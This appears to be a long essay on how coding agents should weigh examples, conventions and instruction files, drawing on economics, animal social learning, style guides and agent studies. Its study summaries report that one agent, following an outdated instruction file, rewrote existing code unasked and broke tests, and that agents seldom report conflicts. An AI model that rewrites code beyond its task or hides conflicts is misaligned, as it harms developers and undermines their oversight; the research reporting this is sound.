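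Explaining the reason for an instruction or example helps a model interpret it less literally. Anthropic gives the example of an instruction never to use ellipses, which works better when the prompt explains that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud and cannot pronounce them. The model can then avoid other unpronounceable symbols too. Similarly, a developer who provides a set of cheerful sample replies could explain that they are all under forty words because customers read them on a watch. This makes it clear that the length matters and gives the model less reason to treat the tone as a requirement.

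A developer who puts demonstrations inside XML tags might not expect that, by the letter of the Model Spec, they then have no authority of their own. This is because OpenAI recommends putting untrusted material in specially labelled blocks or a structured format such as XML, so that the model will not mistake it for instructions. A model will very likely imitate the demonstrations anyway, but it is safer to say in ordinary text outside the tags that they should be followed, and in which respects, for instance: "The replies below show the tone and length we want. The names and prices are invented."

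### When a template defeats the user's aim

Ranking by source does not help when one person wants two incompatible things. Suppose a manager asks an agent to prepare a staff survey and writes: "Copy this template. It has to be anonymous, so that people will be frank." But the template's first question requires an employee number.

The agent should copy the template without comment only if the manager has already dealt with the employee number field, either in the request ("keep the employee number, the software strips it out") or after an earlier warning. The manager gave an explicit instruction and may know something the agent doesn't. Perhaps the survey software uses the number to stop people answering twice and then deletes it. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to give operators this sort of benefit of the doubt. For example, an airline that forbids its assistant to discuss the weather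 probably has a business reason, such as not wanting to seem to predict delays. A possible good reason supports keeping the field, but the agent should still mention it. OpenAI's default is that a model should not deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding, and a manager who has overlooked the field would certainly want to know.

An agent can reasonably make small corrections to a template without reporting them. People copy templates to get a result, the manager has said what the result should be, and most people don't want a note about every small repair. If the title still has last year's date, the agent should change it without comment. But if it removes the employee number field, it should tell the manager, because it may be wrong about what the field is for. If the software needs the field, the survey will fail or collect duplicate answers,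 and a manager who believes they have an exact copy will not know where to look for the cause.

Copying with a warning leaves the decision to the manager and takes only a sentence or two, such as "I kept the required employee number from the template, but it may let someone trace answers to individuals. You can delete question 1 if you don't need it." Similarly, when a user asks Claude to fix a bug in a way it disagrees with, Askell and colleagues want it to voice its concern and then fix the bug the user's way. Copying with a warning is the right choice when the manager will read the draft before using it, which is probably most cases.

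When an agent works unattended or its report is long, however, the manager may miss the warning, so the agent should consider which version would do less damage if that happened. Leaving the field out of the survey might let in some duplicate answers, while including it might attach several hundred employees' numbers to their complaints. Here the agent would do better to leave the field out and say so at the top of its report, which also meets OpenAI's request that an agent make its best guess and openly say so.

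If the agent will be the one sending the survey to the staff, it is best to ask the manager first. Only the manager knows what the field is for, the answer takes a minute, and nobody can make a survey anonymous after people have filled it in. When the user may have made a mistake, OpenAI wants the model to lean towards asking before an action that could have serious consequences. It also warns that trivial questions waste people's time and that stating an assumption is often better than asking. While it waits for the answer, the agent can prepare the other questions and the mailing list.

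The agent should also speak up about problems in examples that nobody asked it to copy. Askell and colleagues expect Claude, when asked to fix one bug, to point out others it notices, though not necessarily to fix them. By that standard, the agent that writes `read_author` should include the length check there, tell the developer that `read_title` lacks one, and leave `read_title` alone until the developer replies. Models may need prompting to do this, since He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *ConInstruct* that models are good at detecting conflicts in their instructions but rarely tell users about them.

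## Deciding how much checking an example needs

An agent has to look for a missing length check before it can warn a developer about it, and looking takes time. How thoroughly an agent should check an example depends mainly on how likely the example is to be faulty and how much harm a copied fault would do. A short calculation shows how to combine the two.

### When a check pays for itself

An agent that finds an example can copy it as is, check it before copying, or work without it. Six quantities determine which option takes the least of people's time, measured in minutes. The figures below are invented. One set is for a field name such as `dueDate`, and the other is for code that handles messages from strangers, such as `read_title`.

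| Quantity | Field name | Message-handling code |
|---|---|---|
| *p*, the chance that the example is sound | 0.99 | 0.9 |
| *L*, the loss from copying a faulty example | 4 | 1000 |
| *R*, the cost of working afresh | 5 | 5 |
| *c*, the cost of a check | any | 1 |
| *d*, the chance that the check catches a fault | any | 0.7 |
| *f*, the chance that the check rejects a sound example | any | 0.05 |

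Assume for now that fresh work is always sound. The average costs are then:

- Copying unchecked: (1 − *p*) × *L*
- Working afresh: *R*
- Checking first: *c* + *p* × *f* × *R* + (1 − *p*) × [*d* × *R* + (1 − *d*) × *L*]

In the last line, the agent always pays for the check. If the example is sound, a false alarm occasionally makes the agent redo the work for nothing. If the example is faulty, the agent either catches the fault and works afresh, or misses it and suffers the loss. Subtracting this line from the first shows that checking beats unchecked copying when

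(1 − *p*) × *d* × (*L* − *R*) > *c* + *p* × *f* × *R*

The left side is the average saving from faults caught. The right side is the price of the check plus the needless rework.

For the field name, *L* is smaller than *R*, so the left side is negative and no check is worthwhile, however quick or accurate. Catching a bad name would make the agent spend five minutes to avoid a loss of four. The answer can change when other software relies on the names. If a wrong name would break the library's phone app and cause a loss of 200 minutes, a check as good as the one in the right-hand column would save 1.4 minutes on average and take 1.2, so it would barely be worthwhile.

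For the message-handling code, checking the example takes 1.2 minutes and saves about 70 on average compared with copying it unchecked. In total, copying unchecked takes 100 minutes on average, checking first takes 32, and writing the code afresh takes 5. Checking first still takes that long because this check misses three faults in ten. On these figures, the agent should write the code itself unless it has a check that catches about 97% of faults.

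That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that fresh work is sound. A language model learned to program from code with the same kinds of fault, so it may well omit the length check even without a faulty example to copy. If its fresh work had a 3% chance of a fault that wasted as much time, working afresh and checking the example first would both take about 35 minutes on average. Above 3%, using the checked example is the better choice.

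The agent can also decide how much checking each part of an example needs. It can copy the argument order from `read_title` right away and spend its effort checking the line that moves the text.

The calculation leaves out several things. The new function may become an example for the next one, so *L* should include later copies of the fault. A check of `read_title` may also reveal the hole already in the program, which is worth finding even if nobody ever writes `read_author`. Both omissions make checking look less valuable than it is. Leaving out tests and human review has the opposite effect, since they may catch a copied fault before it does harm. An agent can also glance first and look harder only if something seems odd, which takes less effort than one fixed check. Realistic values for *d* and *f* must be measured, because agents differ in how often they recognise faults.

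The hardest quantity to estimate is *p*. With the other figures for the message-handling code unchanged, skipping the check makes sense only if the agent is more than 99.8% sure the example is sound. An agent that has seen the same pattern in ten places might feel that sure.

### When ten matching examples count as one

Suppose the C program has ten functions like `read_title`, none with a length check. Perhaps they don't need one, because another part of the program rejects long messages first. How strongly the missing checks support this explanation depends on how the ten functions came about.

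Suppose the agent starts out thinking a function is equally likely to need a check or be safe without it, and a programmer who thinks the question through gets it right nine times in ten. If one such programmer left out the check, the odds are 9 to 1 that the function is safe without it, which is the 90% in the table. If three programmers each thought it through separately and left out the check, the odds would rise to 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 to 1, or 99.9%, and the agent could skip its own review of the example. But if one programmer wrote the first function and the others pasted it, the odds stay at 9 to 1, even with a hundred copies.

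An agent can sometimes tell whether similar examples were copied or written independently. Identical comments or a repeated misspelling suggest copying, and the project's version history shows who wrote what and when. Separate authors are not always independent, since they may have learned from the same tutorial. In projects where agents write much of the code, copying is more likely.

This can happen even when everyone is careful. Economists call one version of it an information cascade. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) used the idea to explain why groups of people settle on the same behaviour. A later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), gives a simple case in which Ann, Bob and Carol decide in turn whether to adopt something. Each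 has some private evidence, which is right more often than not, and can see what the earlier people chose but not why.

1. Ann follows her own evidence, so her choice reveals it.
2. Bob combines his evidence with Ann's. If they agree, he does the same as Ann. If they disagree, they cancel out, and he follows his own.
3. Carol sees that Ann and Bob both adopted. Even if her own evidence is against it, she is outnumbered two to one, so she adopts too.

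Carol's choice is sensible, but she would have made it whatever her evidence was, so the next person learns nothing from it. That person is in Carol's position and also adopts, as does everyone after. On average, fewer than four people act on their own evidence before a cascade starts, even when that evidence is very weak. If each person's evidence is right with probability *s*, the cascade settles on the right choice with probability *s*² / (*s*² + (1 − *s*)²). For evidence that is right 60% of the time, this is 69%, even after a thousand people have joined. If they could all see one another's evidence, the later ones would almost certainly be right.

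A code project is like the version where people see only choices, but comments, tests and commit messages can supply some of the missing evidence. An agent that writes "the caller has already rejected messages over 64 bytes" beside a function helps the next agent far more than it would by adding an eleventh function without a length check.

Cascades also rest on so little evidence that, as Bikhchandani and colleagues point out, one new piece of public information about as good as a single person's evidence can overturn them. An agent that sends a 500-byte message to one of the ten functions and sees it overwrite memory should give that result more weight than all ten functions combined.

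### What happens when everyone copies

Biologists have studied a similar problem in animals that learn from one another what to eat or where to find it. Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, showed that a species need not gain from copying, even though copying spares an animal the effort of trial and error. He imagined a species, the snerdwump, whose surroundings change from time to time. Some snerdwumps spend effort finding out which behaviour currently works. The others copy a member of the previous generation, which takes no effort.

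Suppose, in Rogers's formula, that investigating for oneself uses up half the benefit of behaving correctly and that the environment changes in one generation out of ten. Investigators then keep 50% of the benefit, while the first copiers get 90%, because nearly everyone they copy has investigated recently. Copiers therefore multiply, but they increasingly copy other copiers, whose information may be many generations old. When copiers make up 89% of the population, they too get only 50% of the benefit, and everyone is as well off as if copying had never evolved. If the last investigators disappeared, the copiers' benefit would fall to nothing.

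Laland (2004) concluded that animals should be selective about when they copy and whom, and collected evidence that many are. Rats tend to choose new foods they smell on another rat's breath, but another rat's choice affects them much less when they already know the foods. Guppies ignore other guppies' choices when they know where food is, unless reaching it means swimming out of sight of the shoal. Small monkeys learned from one another how to open difficult puzzle boxes, but apparently worked out the easy ones alone. When Laland wrote, much of this evidence came from experiments designed to study other questions. Kendal, Boogert and colleagues (2020) report in *Social Learning Strategies* that support for selective copying has since accumulated, in humans as well as other animals.

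Several of Laland's rules suit an agent. "Copy when uncertain" is good advice for a project's field names, which the agent can't work out from first principles, but poor advice for `read_author`, where uncertainty is a reason to check. Laland himself points out that an observer following "copy successful individuals" may not know which traits caused the success. Film stars, for example, influence their fans' politics, though their political views didn't make them rich. Similarly, `read_title` may have run for years without trouble because every message so far was short, which is no evidence that it can handle a long one.

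*Critical Social Learning* (Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda, 2007) proposed one way to avoid Rogers's result, which is to copy first and investigate only if the copied behaviour turns out badly. This is close to the option of checking first in the calculation above. The strategy works only if the copier can tell when the behaviour has turned out badly, and an agent that writes `read_author` won't see any sign of trouble unless it looks for one.

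A computer tournament produced a result more favourable to copying. Rendell and colleagues (2010), in *Why Copy Others?*, offered €10,000 for the best strategy in a simulated world with 100 possible behaviours, whose payoffs changed over time. In each round, a player could try out a new behaviour, observe another player, or use a behaviour it already knew. Only using a known behaviour earned a payoff. The winner of the 104 strategies entered learned almost entirely by copying, although most theory at the time favoured a mixture of copying and trial and error. When the organisers restricted the winning strategy to trial and error, it came last among the finalists.

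Copying worked because the players being copied had already chosen the best behaviour they knew, whereas a new attempt was random. When Rendell and colleagues removed this selection, copying did badly. The winning strategy also gave less weight to older information, and discounted it faster when payoffs changed often. But the strategies that won in competition tended to produce low average payoffs when everyone in a population used the same one, because they relied on other players' discoveries.

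### Where a software project differs

Existing code has passed through a filter like the tournament's. Somebody chose it, perhaps after trying something worse, and users have complained about what didn't work. This makes it a better starting point than a random guess, and usually better than a snippet of unknown origin. But the filter removes only faults that somebody notices. Users complain about a wrong due date within days, whereas a missing length check causes no trouble until someone sends a long message. Existing code is therefore least trustworthy where faults are hardest to see, which often includes security.

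The tournament also rewarded strategies for outcompeting others, while a company that runs many agents cares about how the whole project turns out. If its agents all copy in the same way, the low payoffs in populations with a single strategy are the more relevant result. Rogers's point about old information also applies to agents. A code library can change its recommended method while dozens of files still use the old one, and an agent that copies the method found in the most files will choose the old one.

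The comparison does not hold for conventions, though. The snerdwump's behaviour works or fails regardless of how many others share it, and Bikhchandani and colleagues exclude from their survey cases where people gain directly from making the same choice. That gain is the reason to use matching field names. If nine files copied `dueDate` from a tenth, the developer of the phone app still benefits from having ten files that match. An agent can therefore find the prevailing convention by counting examples, even if they all come from one source.

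Agents also have an advantage over guppies because they can read an example line by line, trace where its data comes from and run it on awkward input, often in less time than it would take to write a replacement. In Rogers's terms, finding out for oneself takes them little effort, which weakens the case for copying a risky method without checking it.

### Where human engineers draw the line

Programmers faced the choice between consistency and correctness long before agents did, and their style guides contain fairly settled answers. In *Style Guides and Rules*, an account of practice at Google, Schwartz separates rules that avoid dangers from rules that only ensure consistency. Indentation rules are in the second group, because agreeing on one width matters more than which width it is. Consistency lets engineers read unfamiliar code faster and lets automatic tools work across the whole company.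 Breaking a consistency rule sacrifices some of these benefits, which is one reason *R* can exceed *L* for a field name.

van Rossum, Warsaw and Coghlan (2001), in *PEP 8*, the style guide for Python's standard library, rank consistency within a single function or module above consistency within a project, and that above consistency with the guide itself. They also tell programmers to "know when to be inconsistent", for example when a guideline would make the code harder to read. Surrounding code that breaks a guideline is a good reason to break it too, they say, though it is also a chance to clean up.

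Google's style guide for the Go programming language is more exact about the limits. Consistency may settle a tie, but it doesn't override clarity or simplicity. Where the guide is silent, authors should follow nearby code that has taken a consistent line. If the nearby code departs from the guide, local consistency stops being an excuse once a change would do any of the following:

- make the departure worse
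- expose it in more of the interfaces that other code uses
- spread it to more files
- introduce an actual bug

These conditions are about style. If an odd naming pattern is no longer excusable once it causes a bug, then consistency with `read_title` can hardly justify leaving out a length check.

Google's C++ guide similarly treats consistency as a good tie-breaker when there is no clear technical argument or long-term direction, but warns against using it to defend an old style without considering the benefits of the new one. Google's public code review guide, which the company archived in November 2025 according to the blog gu-log (2026), puts technical facts and data above opinions and personal preferences. It says new code should match the existing code on points of pure style that no guide covers.

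These norms agree well with the calculation. Matching the surrounding code is enough reason to choose one option over another when both work equally well, but not when one of them causes harm. The guides depend, however, on the author being able to tell these situations apart.

### Slow agents and unwanted rewrites

Many developers would reasonably object that an agent that checks every example is slow and keeps rewriting things they asked it to leave alone. The calculation supports the first complaint. Checking forty sound examples at a minute each takes forty minutes, and a 5% false alarm rate adds two needless rewrites. In the tournament, too, strategies that spent more of their time learning tended to score worse, because they earned something only when they used what they knew.

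The agent should check only a few things, chosen by how much harm a mistake could do. In most tasks it can copy names, layout and file structure without checking them. It should check more carefully where the code handles input from strangers, controls who can see what, moves money or deletes data. One check can also cover many examples. If ten functions handle messages and the agent finds that nothing upstream limits a message's length, that finding applies to all ten. The agent can record it so that the next session doesn't have to repeat the work.

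This will sometimes fail because the agent misjudges how much damage a fault could do. For example, a field name may look harmless even though another company's software depends on it. An agent that is unsure can often find out with little effort by searching for what else uses the code, before it decides whether to check the code itself.

An agent checks an example only to decide what goes into the new work, so avoiding unwanted rewrites of existing code is a separate problem. Van Rossum and colleagues accept leaving older code alone when it predates a guideline and there is no other reason to modify it, and they forbid breaking compatibility just to comply with their guide. When a consistent fix would go beyond the change at hand, Google's Go guide recommends filing a bug report. If the change would make an existing problem worse, Google also allows the author to clean up the old code or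 find an alternative that doesn't add to the problem. An agent with a narrow request should normally choose the alternative and report the old problem.

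## Copying conventions when several ways would work

A convention needs little checking for faults, because every option works. The agent mainly has to find out which option the project uses and whether anyone wants the new work to be different. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu and colleagues ran 5,625 trials to see how agents make this choice.

They wrote a small program for managing tasks, in Python with Flask, a toolkit for building web servers. It had three endpoints for tasks (create, update and list) and three for projects, each in its own file. The agent had to add an endpoint that returns a single task. It could send the task's identifier as the number `1` or as the text `"1"`, and the hidden tests that ran afterwards accepted either. The requirements never changed, so any shift in the agents' choices came from the examples or instructions they received. The researchers studied five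 other choices in the same way:

| Choice | What agents do without examples | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Number, `1` | Text, `"1"` |
| Field name | `project_id` | `projectId` |
| Yes-or-no field | `completed` | `is_completed` |
| Shape of the reply | The task's fields alone | The fields wrapped in an outer field called `data` |
| Missing task | The endpoint returns the error itself | The endpoint raises an error that central code turns into a reply |
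| Priority label | A lookup table | A chain of if-then tests |

The four agents were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, running in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, running in Codex CLI, OpenAI's programming agent. Each agent attempted each version of a task 15 times, starting each time from a fresh copy of the program.

### How agents treat a consistent precedent

In the first stage, the researchers deleted all six endpoints and left only the data model and the basic set-up. This showed what the agents do by default, when no relevant example is present. All four had the same defaults, and 359 of 360 runs followed them. Zhu and colleagues observe that each default is the most direct way to do the job in Python and Flask. For instance, the database stores the identifier as a number, so returning a number takes no conversion.

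In the second stage, the researchers put the six endpoints back and edited only the choice under study. When all six did the opposite of the default, the agents followed them in 359 of 360 runs. Agents had picked the lookup table in 59 of 60 runs without examples, but they never picked it once every endpoint used a chain of if-then tests.

Throughout the second stage, the task description told the agents to follow the conventions of the existing code. The result therefore shows that agents can recognise a consistent convention and keep to it when asked, but not that they would do so unprompted. Zhu and colleagues chose this wording because many projects' contributor guidelines say much the same, so the set-up is realistic for those projects.

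Other evidence suggests that code alone can have a much weaker influence. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, gave agents projects whose code demonstrated good practices, such as storing money in whole cents, but included no written standard. The agents used the demonstrated practice in only 33% of their decisions. The missing instruction may not fully explain the gap, because these agents faced a different kind of choice, in which one option was usually worse than the other. A designer who wants agents to match the existing code should still tell them to.

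### How many examples, and in which files

Most projects are less consistent than this, so the researchers also mixed the two options in each pair, varying how many files used the one they called the alternative. The alternative was the option agents avoid by default, except for priority labels, where it was the lookup table.

| Existing files that use the alternative | Runs in which the new endpoint used it |
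|---|---|
| None | 0 of 360 |
| One task file | 74 of 359 (21%) |
| Two task files | 175 of 360 (49%) |
| All three task files | 347 of 360 (96%) |
| All three project files, no task files | 13 of 360 (4%) |
| All six files | 359 of 360 |

These averages cover very different cases. Sonnet used text identifiers in 10 of 15 runs when just one file had them. No agent used `is_completed` in more than one of 15 runs until all three task files used it. When every task file wrapped its replies, Sonnet wrapped its own in only 8 of 15 runs and Opus in only 9, but both always did so when the project files agreed.

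It was reasonable for the agents to give the task files priority, since the new endpoint concerned tasks. In all 45 Sonnet runs where some project files used text identifiers and the task files used numbers, Sonnet had the project files in its context, and it discussed the difference in 22 transcripts, so the agents hadn't simply overlooked those files. The experiment can't show whether agents preferred the task files because they dealt with the same subject as the endpoint or because of their location in the program, since the two always coincided.

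Which task file held the example could matter more than the number of examples. When two of the three task files had text identifiers, GPT-6 Sol used them in 0 of 15 runs if the two files were create and update, in 8 if they were create and list, and in all 15 if they were update and list. Sonnet used `projectId` in 11 of 15 runs when only the list file had it, and in none when the create and update files both had it. Placement had no clear effect on Opus in its one test.

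Zhu and colleagues do not explain why the list file had so much influence. The agents may have used it as their example because listing tasks is the existing operation most like returning a single task. Counting how many files used each convention would have predicted these choices badly. In a project with mixed conventions, the style of new code may depend on which file the agent treats as the closest match.

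### Written rules against examples

A team may want new code to differ from the old. In the third stage, the researchers set all six endpoints to one option and asked for the other in different ways. They tested identifiers and reply shapes with two of the agents. A run counted as a success only if it passed the hidden tests and used the requested option.

| What the task description added | Sonnet, identifiers | GPT-6 Sol, identifiers | Sonnet, reply shape | GPT-6 Sol, reply shape | Total |
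|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 60 |
| A written rule | 15 | 14 | 15 | 15 | 59 of 60 |
| A code example | 0 | 15 | 8 | 15 | 38 of 60 |
| Both | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 60 of 60 |

The identifier rule required the agent to use text identifiers in the new endpoint, even if the existing code did otherwise. The example was a snippet that used text identifiers, with no explanation. GPT-6 Sol treated the snippet as a request every time. Sonnet never treated the identifier snippet as a request, although in the second stage it had been the quickest to copy text identifiers from an existing file.

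The comparison slightly favours the rule, because the rule included a statement of its priority and the example did not. The trials don't show how well a snippet would do with the words "use this form even though the older endpoints don't". But anyone who adds those words has more or less written a rule, so the practical advice is still to state that the new form replaces the old one, though an example can show what it looks like.

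The researchers then repeated the main tests in four existing open-source projects, written in Python, Go and TypeScript. Agents matched the related code's error handling in all 945 runs that passed the tests and had a recognisable pattern. They matched the shape of its replies in 355 of 417 runs. In the other 62, the related code wrapped its replies, but the agent left them unwrapped, which was its default. Sonnet did this in all 30 such runs in the Go project, but never in two of the other projects. When the existing code left replies unwrapped, a rule to wrap them raised successes from 0 to 117 out of 120.

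These projects make the findings more convincing, but the evidence is still narrow. Every trial added an endpoint to a web server, and the evidence on placement and the number of examples comes only from the purpose-built program. Zhu and colleagues measured only which option the agents chose, not whether matching code was easier to maintain, which is the usual reason for wanting it.

### Whether instruction files help

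In the open-source projects, the rule was in the instruction file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. In the purpose-built program, a rule worked 60 out of 60 times in the instruction file and 60 out of 60 times in the task description. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 26.3% of 22,854 popular, active projects have at least one of the two files in their main folder.

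Most research on instruction files measures whether they help agents complete tasks, and the results are disappointing. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four agents on 300 tasks from well-known projects and 138 from 12 less familiar projects whose developers had written instruction files. The developers' files raised success rates by 2.4% on average. Model-generated files lowered them by 0.5% on the first set of tasks and 2% on the second. None of these changes was statistically significant, though the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. Generated files also raised costs by 20% and 23%, and the developers' files by up to 19%. An earlier abstract of the paper reported that instruction files generally reduce success, but that claim is absent from the later version.

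The agents did respond to the files. They ran uv, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the project, which helps explain the higher cost. Many of the files described the project's layout, but these descriptions did not help agents find the relevant code sooner.

Success rates can't show whether an instruction file helps with conventions, however. For the 138 new tasks, Gloaguen and colleagues wanted tests that would accept any implementation that solved the problem, so an agent that adopted the project's naming style would score no better than one that ignored it. A rule can therefore change the agent's choice in nearly every run, as Zhu and colleagues found, without changing the success rate. Gloaguen and colleagues consider instruction files useful for stating unusual practices, and recommend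 including only what the project's README does not already cover.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also found no clear effect on success. With the instruction file, Claude Code's pass rate rose from 53.3% to 55.6%, and Codex's fell from 58.8% to 56.9%. With at most 17 tasks per agent, this comparison would have missed even a 30-point effect nearly half the time. The failures are more informative. In one, the agent implemented a requested optimisation in full but introduced a bug that knowing more about the project would not have prevented.

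*Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) found that rules improve performance, but that random rules helped as much as expert-chosen ones. If that holds more widely, a higher success rate with a rules file is weak evidence that the file's advice is good.

The evidence on speed is mixed. Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, had Codex recreate 124 small changes from ten projects. The median run was 28.6% shorter with an instruction file, though they did not fully check whether the results were correct. They chose files that covered conventions, structure and the project's purpose, and no change exceeded 100 lines, which may explain why they found savings where Gloaguen and colleagues found extra cost. Khatri describes one way a file can save time. In one project, the file included a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes,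 and Claude Code ran it 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7.

Agents follow instruction files less reliably in everyday use than in the controlled trials. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) checked 2,053 instructions against changes agents made in real projects. On average, agents complied with an instruction in 59.8% of the changes it applied to. The median was 100%, because agents tended to follow a given instruction either always or never.

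Some of the apparent noncompliance is measurement error. Voria and colleagues had a language model write the scripts that checked compliance, and only 71% of a sample tested the right thing. The most common mistake was copying an example too literally. When an instruction file illustrated a rule with a particular file name, the script tested for that name instead of the rule.

A team that adopts agents may still be better off with an instruction file than without one. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) reports that projects of all kinds worked faster after adopting agents, but that nearly all the loss of code quality occurred in projects with no written configuration for the agents. The comparison is observational, and teams that write such files may be more careful in general.

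### Following the nearest precedent

Given these findings and the reasons for wanting consistency, an agent choosing among equally correct options should follow the nearest precedent unless someone with authority over the work has said otherwise.

The agent gains nothing by using its own default, which would only add a second style to the project. Explicit wishes take priority over matching existing code because a team needs a way to change its conventions.

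The "nearest" example should mean the one with the same users as the new code. The library's phone app reads loans and reservations, often on the same screen, so the reservations endpoint should match the loans endpoint even if the two files are in different folders. A report for the accounts department may be in the next file but have completely different readers. Still, a shared folder or subject is a useful clue to who will use the new work, and often the only clue an agent has.

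The agent also has to be sure the options are equivalent. Zhu and colleagues' tests accepted an identifier as a number or as text, but a phone app that looks for the number 5512 may fail to match the text "5512".

### When the precedents are mixed

Suppose the library's program has twelve endpoints with names like `dueDate` and eight with names like `due_date`. The agent should first look for a pattern in which names are used where. Perhaps the phone app uses the twelve and the staff website uses the eight. Then there are two consistent conventions, and the agent only needs to know who will use the new endpoint.

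If there is no such pattern, the agent can follow the endpoints most closely connected with the new one, then the more common style, then the more recent one. This order is a matter of judgment, but it gives priority to the people who will use the new code. A mismatch between loans and reservations will confuse the phone app's maintainer every week, while a mismatch between reservations and some distant part of the program may never bother anyone.

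When the evidence remains evenly balanced, the agent should pick one style, use it throughout the new work, and mention the split in a sentence so that the team can settle it. Stopping to ask is rarely worthwhile for a name that is easy to change, but it is worthwhile if outside companies are about to start using the endpoint.

An agent has reason to search the whole project for both styles, because the placement of examples can change which style it copies. GPT-6 Sol went from never using text identifiers to always using them when the researchers moved one of two examples to a different file. An agent that copies the first good match it finds may choose a different style each time someone rearranges the code. The full search takes a few seconds and shows the agent how mixed the precedents are.

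### When a migration is half finished

The choice is harder when a team is changing its convention. Suppose the library's developers have decided to replace `dueDate` with `due_date` everywhere and have converted four of their twenty endpoints. If the instruction file specifies `due_date` for new endpoints, the agent should use it, even though the other sixteen endpoints still use `dueDate`.

Current agents would very probably follow a written standard over code that contradicts it. Mohammadi and colleagues gave agents both, and the agents followed the standard in all 39 trials, even when the researchers reversed the content so that the code showed good practice and the standard required something worse, such as dividing money into fractional amounts.

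Following an instruction file is harmful when the file is out of date. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) mentions a case at Supabase, a company that makes database software. For 13 days after its dashboard moved to version 19 of React, a toolkit for web pages, an instruction file for agents still listed version 18. In a further experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues, agents chose the better practice in every decision when a correct standard agreed with the code, in 33% when they had only the code, and in none when the standard was wrong. On those figures, a team would do better to delete an outdated standard than to leave it in place.

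Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which an outdated instruction file specified one convention and all the code used another. They had Claude Code and Codex CLI add a feature to each. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex mentioned it in only 2 of 80, and in 20 runs it rewrote existing code to match the file. The project's tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs.

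Xu and Wu think the agents behaved this way because the model receives the instruction file as an instruction but receives code as tool output, which ranks lower. To test a remedy, they added a sentence to the user's personal instruction file telling the agent to follow the existing code wherever documentation disagreed with it, and to list the disagreements. The agents then followed the code in 91.4% of choices and stopped rewriting it.

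Xu and Wu's sentence would be a mistake in the library's project. In all 40 test projects the file was out of date, but during a migration the file describes a style that the code has not fully adopted yet. An agent given the sentence would see sixteen endpoints that contradict the file and add a seventeenth in the style the team is trying to abandon. It would at least report the conflict, so an attentive developer could correct the mistake.

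When a written rule requires one style but most of the code uses another, the project's version history can often show whether the team is moving towards the rule or away from it. If somebody added the rule last month and the newest endpoints follow it, the team is moving towards it. If the rule is two years old and developers have since converted the code to another style, the team has moved away from it. When the history doesn't settle the question, the agent should follow the written rule, because someone asked for it, and say prominently that most of the code differs.

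In either case, the agent should not convert existing endpoints on its own initiative. Teams often migrate in stages because other programs still expect the old names. A team can prevent most of these problems with a rule that covers both old and new code, such as "New endpoints use `due_date`. Older ones still use `dueDate`. Leave those alone unless the task is to convert them." The team has to remember to remove the last two sentences once the migration is complete.

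If nobody has written a rule, the agent must infer what the team wants from the four converted endpoints. A commit message such as "start moving field names to the new style" is good evidence, though the team may have since dropped that plan. Without such evidence, the agent should match the endpoints nearest to its own and mention that the newest ones differ.

### When nobody remembers the reason

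An agent will often find an unexplained choice that looks strange. Suppose every part of the library's program uses a long chain of if-then tests to turn a loan's status code into words, and the developer who chose this over a lookup table has left.

For new code of the same kind, the agent should normally use an if-else chain like the existing one, even though a lookup table would be slightly neater. There may have been a good reason for the chain, and switching to a table carries a small risk of breaking something the agent does not understand. Even if there was no good reason, using the chain keeps the new code consistent with the code around it and adds only a few lines.

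An agent should first look briefly for the reason behind a convention. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (2026) describes RepoNorm, a system that collects a project's requirements and conventions before any particular task begins, and searches the version history when the current files leave a question open. In one example, Tiktoken, a library that divides text into tokens, contains code that recovers from a certain kind of broken character. The code and a comment about it suggest that new code for the same job should handle such characters too. An agent that didn't see the reason for this handling might have thought it needlessly complicated and left it out.

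The agent can stop following the existing convention when it no longer works as well as the alternatives. A chain of six tests is harmless, but a chain covering two hundred status codes in a new feature would be slow to read and easy to get wrong. The agent should then use a lookup table for the new feature, leave the old chains alone, and tell the developer why the two differ.

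## Checking an example for faults before copying it

An agent that matches the code around it can copy that code's mistakes along with its style. Fault propagation, the reappearance of an example's error or vulnerability in new work, is hard to study in ordinary projects because nobody knows what the agent would have written if the example had been sound. Sun and colleagues therefore gave agents the same task in two versions of a project, one where the similar code was safe and one where it wasn't. They used small web applications, where they controlled nearly everything the agent could read, and real programs in C and C++.

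### Web applications with good and bad neighbours

In each web task, an agent had to write a complete new application, such as one that stores users' text templates and fills in the blanks. Sun and colleagues chose 24 applications and had the agents write each one in four programming frameworks, for 96 tasks in total. Up to five finished applications sat beside the agent's folder. They had other purposes and the new application didn't use them, so the agent could finish without opening any of them.

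Every neighbour came in a safe and an unsafe version, and both passed the same tests of ordinary use. An unsafe one might store passwords as plain text, or let a visitor read private files on the server by sending a specially written file name. A third condition had no neighbours. Sun and colleagues then ran the agent's application and counted an attempt as a success only if the application passed every test of whether it worked and withstood every attack they made on it.

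On average, unsafe neighbours lowered the success rate by 3.4 percentage points compared with having no neighbours, and safe ones raised it by 4.4. All three agents (Z.ai's GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) did better with safe neighbours than with none, and worse with unsafe ones, but not all of them gained more from safe neighbours than they lost from unsafe ones. The effects are small, as one would expect when the agent doesn't need to read the neighbours.

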